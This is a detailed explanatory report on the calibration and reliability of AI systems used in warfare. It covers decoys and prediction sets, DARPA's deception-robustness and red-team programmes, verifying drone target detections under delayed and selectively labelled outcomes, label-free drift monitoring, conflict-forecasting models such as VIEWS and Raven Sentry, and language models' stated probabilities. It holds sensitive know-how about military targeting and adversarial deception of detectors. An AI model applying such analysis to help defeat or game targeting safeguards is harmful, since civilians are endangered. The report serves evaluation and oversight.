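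The result also depended on having labelled images from the new places. The researchers used them to measure coverage for many combinations of settings, and the figure of seven comes from the combinations that just reached 90 percent. They say that tools for estimating the settings automatically would be very useful. For artificial noise, the multiplier suggested by their theory proved too loose, so they used a smaller one that gave enough coverage in their tests but is not supported by a proof.

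Most physical deception changes an image by more than such sets allow for. For example, for an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the sets might allow for a total change of 0.5, measured as straight-line distance. That would permit a change of 0.005 in every pixel, which nobody would see. A net that covers 2,000 pixels and darkens each by 0.3 changes the image by about 13.4, roughly 27 times the limit. Raising the limit that far would put nearly every label into nearly every set.

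Decoys violate a more basic assumption of robust sets, which is that an image may change a little but its true label stays the same. A decoy looks like a tank but has a different label. Only the allowance for complete changes can cover decoys, and at a 90 percent target that allowance must stay below 10 percent of cases. Sixty decoys among 160 detections make up 37.5 percent, and even twelve decoys added to the original 100 detections would exceed the limit, at about 10.7 percent.

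Vehicles that the detector misses, like the camouflaged ones in the Ukrainian report, get no prediction set, so changing the threshold cannot help with them.

### DARPA's work on deception

DARPA has run two programmes on the problem. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, funded theory, defences and public tools for testing those defences, including Armory, a testbed where researchers can attack defended models. The second, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to defeat AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions.

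Researchers in this field usually report a model's accuracy under attack. Like the Maven figures, this doesn't show whether the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Testers could find out just by recording the model's confidence with each answer.

A red team could also measure how the results change over several rounds, which a fixed set of attacks cannot show. If the developers recalibrate after each round and the red team then adapts, the results would give a rough estimate of s, the strength of the enemy's reaction in the retraining example. A value well below 1 would suggest that regular recalibration can keep up with the enemy. However, the actual enemy may react more strongly than a friendly team with its own budget and habits.

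## Checking calibration when outcomes are late, missing or selected

Measuring calibration in a new theatre requires the confidence the software gave each detection at the time and a verified answer to compare it with. A red team already knows which objects are tanks because it put them there. In war, someone has to establish this afterwards, and nobody can measure calibration until then. Photographs alone are not enough, as the example of two theatres with identical images showed.

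### How armed forces find out what a detection was

Verified answers come from several places:

- Later imagery. A drone returns and looks from another angle or with another sensor. By then the vehicle may have moved, and a good decoy may fool the new sensor too.
- *Battle damage assessment* (BDA). After a strike, analysts study video and images to judge what it did.
- Captured ground. Troops can walk up to a wreck and identify it, but only where the front has moved.
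- Intercepted messages. An enemy unit may report losing a tank. If it suspects that someone is listening, it may also report losses it never had.
- Outside investigation. Inspectors, auditors and journalists visit sites and question witnesses, often months or years later.

*Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, gives a detailed public account of how well strike outcomes were recorded in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. The campaign took place long before neural networks were used to identify vehicles, so the figures describe the outcome records and not a classifier. The mission database held strike data on 862 numbered targets. GAO found damage reports for 432 targets and could match 357 of them with strike data. The other 505 targets in the database (59 percent) had no usable outcome.

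The damage reports also came late, and GAO notes that pilots and planners repeatedly complained about this during the war. Analysts often assessed a target only after several aircraft had bombed it, so nobody could tell which bomb had caused which damage. GAO's own method ran into the same problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Paul Kaminski, objecting that GAO had averaged all the strikes between one damage assessment and the next. No damage assessments exist for the Tomahawk missile attacks on Iraq's Al Muthanna chemical-weapons site, according to *TAB F*, the US Department of Defense's account of the site's bombing.

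Some recorded outcomes were wrong. The Air Force reported that the F-117 stealth aircraft had hit its targets with 80 percent of its bombs, but GAO put the rate between 41 and 60 percent. Some reported hits had no supporting video, and other evidence contradicted some of them. If both figures cover the same bombs, at least a quarter of the reported hits lacked good support.

Even an accurate damage report may not contain the outcome needed to check calibration, such as whether the target was correctly identified. GAO rated a target "fully successful" if the damage made another strike unnecessary, so a barn mistaken for a command post and bombed could receive that rating.

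Wartime damage assessments concluded that the coalition had destroyed 16 of 21 suspected nuclear, biological and chemical sites. United Nations inspectors later visited more than 60 locations in connection with chemical weapons alone. They found evidence at three places that such weapons had been present during the campaign. One of the three, Khamisiyah, had never been on the list of 21, and inspectors first visited it in October 1991, about eight months after the fighting stopped.

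Delays of this length are normal in some civilian fields. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) says banks take 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent and 12 to 36 months to learn the outcome of a consumer loan, though they usually do find out eventually.

The outcomes that arrive first can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a force attacks 100 vehicles. Sixty explode in a way that shows they carried ammunition, and analysts confirm them as military the same day. The other 40 take weeks to check, and only 25 of them prove to be military. A reliability diagram drawn that first evening would put the share of military vehicles at 100 percent, but the final share is 85 percent.

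### Outcomes known only for what was attacked

A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes this example from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues to explain *selective labels*, where an earlier decision determines which cases have outcomes. Medicine has an older name, verification bias, for a closely related problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if only some patients have the definitive examination.

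A model can cause this selection itself. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker sees an outcome only if the model's score reaches a threshold. If a force attacks only detections scored 0.7 or more, it will collect few outcomes for those scored 0.3. If 60 percent of those were actually tanks, the force could not learn this from its damage reports.

Selection can also hide overconfidence above the threshold. Suppose a detector gives 200 vehicles a confidence of 0.9, but only 140 of them (70 percent) are military. Analysts review them, approve 100 for attack and reject the other 100. Of the attacked vehicles, 85 are military, compared with 55 of the rejected ones. Five of the 15 non-military vehicles attacked burn so badly that nobody can identify them, so the record lists them as military, which is what the crew believed they were. The record therefore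 shows that 90 of the 100 attacked vehicles were military, which matches the detector's confidence.

| Vehicles scored 0.9 | Number | Actually military | Recorded as military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 85 | 90 |
| Rejected by analysts | 100 | 55 | no record |
| All | 200 | 140 (70%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

The detector is overconfident by 20 percentage points, yet its stated confidence of 90 percent matches the record exactly. The analysts' selection accounts for 15 points of the discrepancy, and the burnt wrecks account for the other five. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the detector would also appear 90 percent correct in a record of 10,000 attacked vehicles.

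The 85 percent describes the detector and the analysts together, so it may not hold even for a commander who cares only about attacked vehicles. If the analysts come to trust the detector's 0.9 and approve nearly everything, the share of attacked vehicles that were correctly identified will drop towards 70 percent.

Reweighting, a standard correction for biased samples, needs at least a few cases of each kind with known outcomes. If analysts always reject vehicles parked beside a hospital, there are no attacked vehicles of that kind to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-makers saw. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. For a target detector, that could mean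 labelling a vehicle as civilian if every analyst would reject it, though any mistake the analysts share would then become part of the ground truth.

The data usually omit some of the reasons for a decision. An analyst may reject a vehicle because washing is hanging next to it, and never record that. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) deals with this harder case by using differences between decision-makers. Suppose two targeting cells receive similar detections, and one approves half of them while the other approves 90 percent. The second cell's outcomes include many vehicles that the first would have rejected. But they still exclude any vehicle that both cells would reject, and no force should attack doubtful vehicles to improve its statistics.

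Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. It scores the model against real outcomes where these are certain and against experts' estimates elsewhere, and reports the results for the two groups separately. A force could do the same with unverified detections, as long as the experts made their estimates before seeing the software's confidence.

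+972 Magazine described a manual check of Israel's Lavender system that used a random sample of only the people the system had already marked, so it couldn't reveal errors among everyone else. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the facts of the reporting contentious and says outsiders can't fully judge them without access to the systems.

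### How many verified outcomes a check needs

Suppose a force can verify a random sample of the detections scored 0.9. It wants a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated detector at most 5 percent of the time (the significance level) and catches an overconfident one 80 percent of the time (the power). If p is the stated confidence and q is the true share of tanks, the number of independent outcomes it needs is roughly

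n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent.

| True share of tanks at 0.9 | Verified outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 20 |
| 0.80 | about 70 |
| 0.85 | about 250 |
| 0.88 | about 1,500 |

With 20 outcomes, the rule is to conclude that the detector is overconfident if five or more detections are wrong. A calibrated detector would fail this test about 4 percent of the time. A detector that is right only 70 percent of the time when it reports 0.9 would fail it 76 percent of the time, slightly below the 80 percent target because the formula is an approximation. An exact calculation shows that 80 percent power requires 25 outcomes.

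So a small check is enough to expose a failure as large as the one in the Air Force's missile test. Finding an error of 5 percentage points takes many more cases, and the figure of 250 applies to only one level of confidence. At a confidence of 0.6, where outcomes vary more, it takes about 600. Checking snow, forest and towns separately would require a sample of this size for each.

These numbers assume that the verified answers are right. If checkers get 5 percent of them wrong in each direction, a perfectly calibrated 0.9 will look like

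0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86,

and a test on 250 outcomes will condemn the detector about two times in three.

Repeated testing also causes false alarms. If a force runs a 5 percent test on a fresh batch of outcomes each month, a calibrated detector has a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in ten months. *WATCH* (2025) uses a method designed for continual checking, in which an imaginary gambler bets, case by case, that the new cases differ from the old ones, at odds that would be fair if they didn't. If they don't differ, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the starting sum is at most 5 percent, however long the betting goes on. *WATCH* adjusts the bets for mild covariate shift, so harmless changes cause fewer alarms, and runs a second gambler who sees only the inputs. If only the main gambler gets rich, the likely cause is concept shift. But the main gambler's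 bets depend on the true labels, so the method needs the same flow of outcomes as adaptive conformal inference.

### A thousand frames of one convoy

A drone that follows a convoy of 20 trucks and records 50 frames of each produces 1,000 detections, but not 1,000 independent outcomes. If the software mistakes a truck for a rocket launcher in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, because the truck, the light and the angle have hardly changed. Counting each truck once leaves 20 outcomes. Even those aren't fully independent, because trucks in a convoy are often the same model, with the same paint and covered in the same dust.

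Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If each group contains m cases, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group, n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose a force verifies 250 vehicles, in ten convoys of 25. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 74 independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 19, which is barely enough to find an error of 20 points. Ten vehicles from each of 25 convoys would be worth about 45 at the same correlation, so a checker with limited time should spread the checks over as many convoys, days and roads as possible.

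### What unlabelled images can reveal

The simplest methods that need only unlabelled images test whether the inputs have changed. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes several. One trains a classifier to tell old data from recent data. If the classifier does better than guessing, the data have changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of a single quantity, such as image brightness.

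These tests raise too many alarms. With 100,000 images on each side, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant and none of the changes mattered in practice. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that the tests take no account of how well the model performs. If an army moved from desert to jungle, they would detect greener images without showing whether the model still worked.

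Out-of-distribution alarms check one image at a time. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) measures how far an image is from the training images in a network's internal features and discards predictions on images that are too far away, which improves accuracy on the rest. A vehicle type that nobody has photographed may well set off such an alarm, but a requisitioned truck won't, because it closely resembles the trucks in the old pictures.

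Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines the model's confidence with how widely its predictions spread over the classes. Garg and colleagues' threshold method came within 2.7 points of the true accuracy on satellite images. They also tested a method that trains two networks on the same data and estimates the error rate as the share of images on which they disagree. That estimate was off by 5.7 points on the satellite images, and by 21 to 30 points when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object. In those cases, both networks were often wrong on the same images.

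Salvador and colleagues go further and correct the confidence:

1. Take labelled images from home and distort them at several strengths.
2. Find the best temperature for each strength.
3. Measure the network's average confidence on the new, unlabelled images.
4. Use the temperature from the distorted set whose average confidence is closest.

This method worked well on artificially distorted photographs and on shifts such as from photographs to sketches. It relies on the network's confidence falling when its accuracy does, which reportedly didn't happen in the Air Force's missile test. There, the method would have matched the new images with nearly undistorted ones from home and barely changed the network's confidence.

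*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method designed to ignore harmless changes. It monitors disagreement among models and raises an alarm when the disagreement suggests worse performance. Its guarantees of few false alarms and reliable detection hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rates varied noticeably between runs.

All of these methods miss pure concept shift. Solozobov demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. He changed the applicants' features, the link between features and repayment, or both, and tracked four monitors based on the features and the model's scores. The monitors moved a great deal when the features changed, but did not move at all in any period when only the link changed. This is true by construction, because the monitors never use the labels. The demonstration is still useful because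 steady readings can easily be mistaken for a sign that nothing has changed.

An opponent can change its methods while keeping a model's inputs the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who do this and says that unsupervised detectors miss the change. An army does the same when it drives requisitioned trucks on the roads farmers use, at the hours they use them.

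### Auditing detections at random

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to verify a random sample of all detections, including those that analysts rejected. Suppose the force in the earlier table checks 40 of its 100 rejected vehicles and finds that 22 are military, or 55 percent. Combined with the 90 recorded among the attacked vehicles, this gives an estimate of

(90 + 55) / 200 = 72.5 percent.

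The check exposes most of the overconfidence, but the estimate is still 2.5 points too high because of the five burnt wrecks. A force could reduce that error by recording "unidentified" as an outcome.

Armed forces have one advantage over judges here, because they can keep watching a vehicle without attacking it, while a judge can learn what a defendant does on release only by releasing them. Watching will often show whether the vehicle is a truck or a rocket launcher, but is less likely to show who owns the truck.

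Checking outcomes mainly takes surveillance time. If each check takes two hours of drone time, 20 checks take 40 hours and 250 take 500, and commanders will want those hours for finding new targets. Sending a patrol instead puts soldiers at risk.

Some of the chosen vehicles will drive off or disappear under trees before anyone can verify them. Replacing them with vehicles that are easier to verify would bias the sample again. Suppose a force picks 100 detections at random, verifies 70 and finds that 56 are military. The other 30 could all be military or all civilian, so the true share in this sample is between 56 and 86 percent, which is a wide range but excludes 90 percent. Auditors would also need to search some randomly chosen areas where the software marked nothing, since a sample of detections can't include the tanks the software missed.

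### Local labels and confidence that expires

A force can collect some labels in the theatre before anyone relies on the software's confidence there. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues split their new labelled cases in two, and a force that recalibrates should do the same, because checking the confidence on the cases used to adjust it makes the calibration look better than it is. With 300 independent local labels at a confidence of 0.9, the force could use 150 to recalibrate and 150 for the check, which would reliably reveal an error of 6 or 7 points.

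Good labels are expensive. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team started with volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial suppliers then did the work with mixed success, and the US agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. These labels record what people see in an image, so if a decoy fools both the labellers and the software, the software's mistake can be counted as correct.

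Local outcomes could also limit the confidence that operators see. One rule would cap the confidence shown for a given score at the one-sided 95 percent lower limit on the share of detections with that score that are correct, calculated from verified local outcomes. If 18 of the first 20 detections with a score of 0.9 prove correct, the cap is 0.72. It rises to 0.84 after 90 of 100 and to 0.86 after 225 of 250. With no local outcomes, the software would show the label without a percentage, and a note that nobody has checked its confidence in this theatre.

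The cap would apply only to the sensor, region and season in which the force collected the outcomes, and it would expire when any of these changed. But a detector that is right 90 percent of the time would show 0.72 for its first weeks, and operators might pass over real threats. The capped number also isn't a calibrated probability, so nobody should feed it into the base-rate correction.

A new sensor or region is easy to notice, but an enemy requisitioning trucks in the middle of a season may be harder to spot. The cap therefore also needs an expiry date, and intelligence staff need a way to cancel it early when they learn of such a change. The input tests and out-of-distribution alarms can't measure calibration, but a sudden jump in their readings is a good reason to suspend the cap and order 20 random checks.

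## Forecasts of attacks and wars, and probabilities stated by language models

A forecast of an attack is in one respect easier to check than a detection. If a model gives a district a 0.2 chance of an attack in the coming week, whether one happened is usually known a week later, while checking a detection can require identifying a burnt wreck. But first outbreaks of violence are rare, so forecasts of them, which matter most, have the fewest outcomes to check against.

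### How a conflict model is built

Civilian researchers have published far more about such models than armed forces have. One prominent system, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), belongs to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, used VIEWS data to forecast monthly deaths in 13,110 squares of land in Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 kilometres across. Their method takes four steps:

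1. For each square and month since 1990, collect past conflict deaths along with data on geography, natural resources, population, climate, vegetation and the economy.
2. Train a classifier to give the chance of at least one death.
3. Train a second model, only on months with deaths, to give a range of likely death counts.
4. Combine the two. If the classifier gives 3 percent, 30 of 1,000 simulated outcomes come from the second model and the other 970 are zero.

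Other teams add news data. One uses topics extracted from more than six million newspaper articles (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*).

These models rely mainly on past violence. Mittermaier and colleagues explain that poverty and political institutions change too slowly to indicate which month a war will start, and that much local data arrives too late to use. Deaths vary from month to month and place to place, so they provide most of the predictive power. Current systems are therefore much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) makes the stronger claim that models built on past patterns of violence cannot predict when new conflicts will appear or existing ones will end.

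A model can be accurate or well calibrated without helping anyone predict where war will break out. Suppose 1,000 districts are at peace and 100 are at war. Over the next month, war breaks out in 10 of the peaceful districts and continues in 80 of those already at war. A model that always forecasts no change is right about 1,070 of the 1,100 districts, or 97 percent, but misses every outbreak. A model that gives every peaceful district a 0.01 probability of war and every district at war a 0.8 probability is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't help anyone find the 10 peaceful districts where war will break out.

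The outcome data are also incomplete, because most conflict datasets rely on news reports. Suppose attacks occur in 20 percent of a region's district-weeks, but reporters learn of attacks in only three-quarters of those district-weeks. A model trained and tested on the reports would look calibrated if it forecast a 15 percent chance of attack, although the true frequency is 20 percent. The gap widens if reporters flee as the fighting gets worse, which is when the forecast matters most.

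### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

The US-led mission in Afghanistan tried a model of this kind, called Raven Sentry, in the last years of the war. It estimated the risk of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres from unclassified data, including past attacks, weather, news, social media and commercial satellite images. Col. Thomas Spahr wrote in the US Army War College's journal in 2024 that the model was 70 percent accurate by October 2020, which was similar to human analysts, and that it worked much faster. The Economist explained in 2024 that this figure meant an attack followed 70 percent of the time when the model gave it the highest probability, 80 to 90 percent.

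On that reading, the 70 percent is evidence about calibration, and the model was overconfident by 10 to 20 percentage points in its top band, a modest error compared with the one in the Air Force's missile test. But results from a single band don't show how often attacks followed a forecast of 30 percent, or how many attacks came without a warning.

The figure also depends on what counts as a correct warning. If insurgents attack somewhere in a province in 70 percent of weeks, a warning that specifies only the province and the week will be right 70 percent of the time without any model. The same rate would be far more impressive for warnings that specify one town and one night. Troops who reinforce a town after a warning may also deter the attack, so that a good forecast is recorded as an error. No Brier score or reliability diagram for Raven Sentry appears to be public.

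### Scoring forecasts of war deaths

ViEWS originally forecast only whether there would be conflict. Its *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) describes a version that also forecasts the number of deaths. A single number is still a poor warning, because the most likely number of deaths in a peaceful country is zero, even if there is a small risk of a very large war.

The VIEWS team therefore organised a challenge to forecast the full range of possible death tolls. Thirteen teams entered 24 models. They submitted up to 1,000 simulated outcomes for each country or square in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October.

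The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to numbers. For each possible death toll x, it compares the forecast probability F(x) of at most x deaths with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

Here y is the actual number of deaths, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score is proper, like the Brier score. Secondary scores measured the probability given to the actual outcome and how narrow the forecast ranges could be while still containing it.

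Suppose a country has a 5 percent chance next month of a war that kills 200 people, and otherwise no one will die. A forecaster who states exactly this scores 0.5 if peace holds (0.05² × 200) and 180.5 if war comes (0.95² × 200), where lower is better. A forecaster who is certain of peace scores 0 if peace holds and 200 if war comes. Over 20 such months with one war, their averages are 9.5 and 10. The first forecaster's average is only 5 percent better, and that forecaster scores worse in 19 of the 20 months. A forecaster who ignores the risk of war can therefore rank first for a long time.

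The organisers scored four simple rules on the country-level test years:

| Rule | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| The last known month repeats, with a little random variation | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| The country's past 12 months, each equally likely | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 22.5 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

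In 2019, knowing a country's past year more than halved the error. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and of very heavy fighting in Ethiopia, it did not reduce the error, and random months from world history gave slightly better forecasts. The figure of 679 for 2023 probably comes from Ethiopia. The last known month was October 2022, just before a ceasefire there, and the rule used that month's deaths as its forecast for each month of the following year.

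The random-months rule gives almost the same forecast for every country. Hegre and colleagues expect the rule to be well calibrated worldwide but very poor for individual countries, much like a detector that gives every object the base rate as its probability.

Simple rules have been hard to beat. In an earlier VIEWS competition on changes in deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change, and even sophisticated ones failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places. According to PRIO, the third rule in the table, Conflictology, led the newer challenge at country level in February 2025, partway through the forecast year. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes a close runner-up, which moves each country at random between conflict states and draws a death toll for the state it lands in. A peaceful country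 therefore always has some chance of war, based mainly on how often such moves happened before.

A version of Conflictology, a rule based on conflict history, also did best for the smaller squares, followed by the models of Mittermaier and colleagues. Those models had consistently beaten such rules in the test years, by small margins. The reversal might be chance, since a few wars dominate any single year, but it is still a reason to trust a forecast made before the event more than a good result on old data, because developers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on years they already know.

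### Before Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research classified the conflict between the two countries as "non-violent", level 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. *Why the Ukraine War Caught Europe by Surprise* (Datawar, 2022) uses this example to argue that a singular event can't be predicted from data on past conflicts. US and British intelligence anticipated the invasion, partly from satellite images of Russian troops massing at the border. The VIEWS data used by Mittermaier and colleagues contain no information of this kind.

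Human judgement performed less well than the comparison suggests. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* shows from the expert literature that many analysts considered a large-scale invasion of Ukraine unlikely, mainly because Russia stood to lose so much. US officials who foresaw the invasion then misjudged the fighting. The commandant of the Marine Corps said that computer models and wargames would have forecast Ukraine's defeat within three or four days.

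The size of a war is hard to forecast even after it starts. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) simulated civil wars in several countries and got very wide ranges of total deaths, because a war can escalate or subside in any year.

ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, forecast 10,809 violent events for October 2023, but 2,583 more occurred. ACLED (2023) reported the next month that much of the excess followed the Hamas attack of 7 October and Israel's bombardment of Gaza. Four of the five largest errors were forecasts that were too low, for Israel, Palestine, Lebanon and Syria. The fifth was a forecast for Ukraine that was too high, which partly offset the others and made the global forecast look more accurate than it was.

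These forecasts were single numbers without probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked. The four low forecasts also came largely from one regional crisis, so they count as much less than four independent errors. This dependence makes it hard to check the probability of an outbreak of war. Suppose a model gives each of 300 independent cases a 1 percent chance of war when the true chance is 3 percent. A test that flags the model if seven or more wars occur would catch the error about 80 percent of the time, and would wrongly flag a calibrated model about 3 percent of the time. If wars cluster by region, the test needs many more cases.

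Using data up to October 2025, VIEWS projected that Ukraine (28,300) and Palestine/Israel (7,700) would have the most battle deaths in 2026. PRIO's (2025) list of the ten countries with the highest projections ended with Burkina Faso at 1,200 and didn't include Iran, where the US air campaign began on 28 February.

This doesn't prove that VIEWS was miscalibrated, because the published figures are averages over many possible outcomes. A 2 percent chance of a war with 30,000 deaths would add only 600 to Iran's average, so the forecast could have included that risk without putting Iran on the list. Averaging also explains how Ukraine's projection could be less than half of the 59,600 deaths recorded there in the first ten months of 2025. A 47 percent chance of 60,000 deaths and a 53 percent chance of almost none would give an average close to the projection, although neither outcome is close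 to it. A government preparing for refugees needs to know both outcomes and their probabilities.

PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. These results measure discrimination. Long wars make the list easier to predict, so a fair comparison would be with a forecaster who repeats the previous year's list.

### Three numbers from one language model

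Language models are now part of the software that US forces use for targeting and planning. They produce text one piece at a time. An analyst who asks a model whether deaths in Sudan will rise sharply in the next two weeks, for example, can get at least three different numbers from it.

- The *next-word probability* is the softmax output for the next piece of text. The model might give "Yes" 0.85. This is the probability of a word, and it can change with the phrasing, because some of the probability may go to "Probably" or "Likely".
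- The *stated confidence* is a figure or phrase in the answer, such as "I am 70 percent sure". The model generates the "70" as it generates any other text, and no count of past successes has to lie behind it.
- The *agreement* is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. If 12 of 20 runs answer yes, it is 0.6. It depends on a randomness setting, also called temperature, which divides the raw scores as temperature scaling does. At a temperature of zero, the runs should all agree, however hard the question is.

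One model can thus give 0.85, 0.7 and 0.6 for the same event. At most one of these is the true probability, and testers have to check the calibration of each separately.

Further training can make a language model's next-word probabilities less well calibrated. Xie and colleagues adapted a language model with eight billion parameters to multiple-choice science questions and found that calibration error rose late in training, as it had in their image classifiers. An armed force that trains a language model on its own manuals could get the same result.

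Agreement across runs has the same weakness as Monte Carlo dropout, because every run uses the same weights and can repeat the same mistake. Measuring agreement also requires a way to group answers that mean the same thing in different words, which matters more for battle plans than for yes-or-no answers.

### Language models as conflict forecasters

A language model's stated confidence did poorly in the most direct test on wars. Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. For each case, the model received 60 days of conflict data, economic indicators and the outputs of two conventional forecasting models, and had to predict whether deaths in the next 14 days would exceed 130 percent of the recent two-week level. Deaths exceeded that level in 21 percent of cases.

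The researchers compared six versions of the task, some of which asked the model to reflect on its uncertainty. After recalibration, the Brier score was 0.165 or 0.166 in every version. A forecaster who always states 21 percent would score

0.21 × 0.79 = 0.166.

The recalibrated confidence therefore had almost no resolution, meaning that it barely separated the cases that escalated from those that didn't. Recalibration can't add that information. However, the confidence may refer to the model's yes-or-no answer and not to escalation itself. If so, recalibrating it without that answer discarded part of the forecast.

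The yes-or-no answers did vary between versions. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of escalations that got a warning. The best version asked the model to name its type of uncertainty, such as conflicting sources or distribution shift, and then gave it an instruction suited to that type. This raised F1 from 0.278 to 0.379. Answering yes every time would have scored 0.347, more than any of the other five versions.

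Unfamiliar wars are a harder test for language models. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compares countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o received only the name of the country and the period, and predicted whether deaths would escalate. Of the 660 cases, drawn from 22 countries, 132 escalated. The table gives the F1 scores.

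| Forecaster | Little coverage | Medium coverage | Heavy coverage | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression on recent violence | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama with recent event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with recent event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

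Llama answered yes in all 210 cases from the countries with the least coverage, though only 25 percent of those cases escalated. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting.

An earlier experiment shows the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked GPT-4 to choose one of four labels for each month, such as "escalate" or "peace". For Sudan, its accuracy was 75 percent, but its other reported scores are exactly what a model would get by choosing the same label every month. Retrieving outside evidence left its accuracy unchanged in Ethiopia and lowered it in Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran.

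Blanket answers like these would mislead anyone who treated agreement between repeated runs as a probability. Nemkova ran the models once, at a temperature of zero, and repeated runs at that setting would almost always have given the same answers. Agreement on the little-covered countries would therefore have been close to 100 percent, while accuracy was 25 percent. Agreement on GPT-4o's blanket no would have been well calibrated, since 115 of the 120 answers were right, but useless as a warning because the answer was always no.

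The comparison with logistic regression puts the language models at a disadvantage. The regression's inputs included recent deaths and how fast they were rising. The language models were first given no data, and then only a three-month trend in the number of events, although the question was about deaths. A language model given the regression's eleven inputs might do better. The study scored only yes-or-no answers, so it did not measure calibration directly. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may not behave the same way.

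Testers also have to make sure that a model isn't simply remembering what happened. There are three common safeguards:

- Ask only about events after the model's training data end. The stated end date isn't always reliable, because developers may add newer data in later training.
- Limit any search to documents published before the forecast. An article written afterwards can reveal the outcome even in passing.
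- Record the forecast before anyone knows the answer. This is the safest method, and the VIEWS challenge used it.

Nemkova and Indukuri's cases run from late 2023 to early 2026, so the earliest may overlap with Llama's training data. Memorized outcomes would have improved its scores, so memorization can't explain the poor results.

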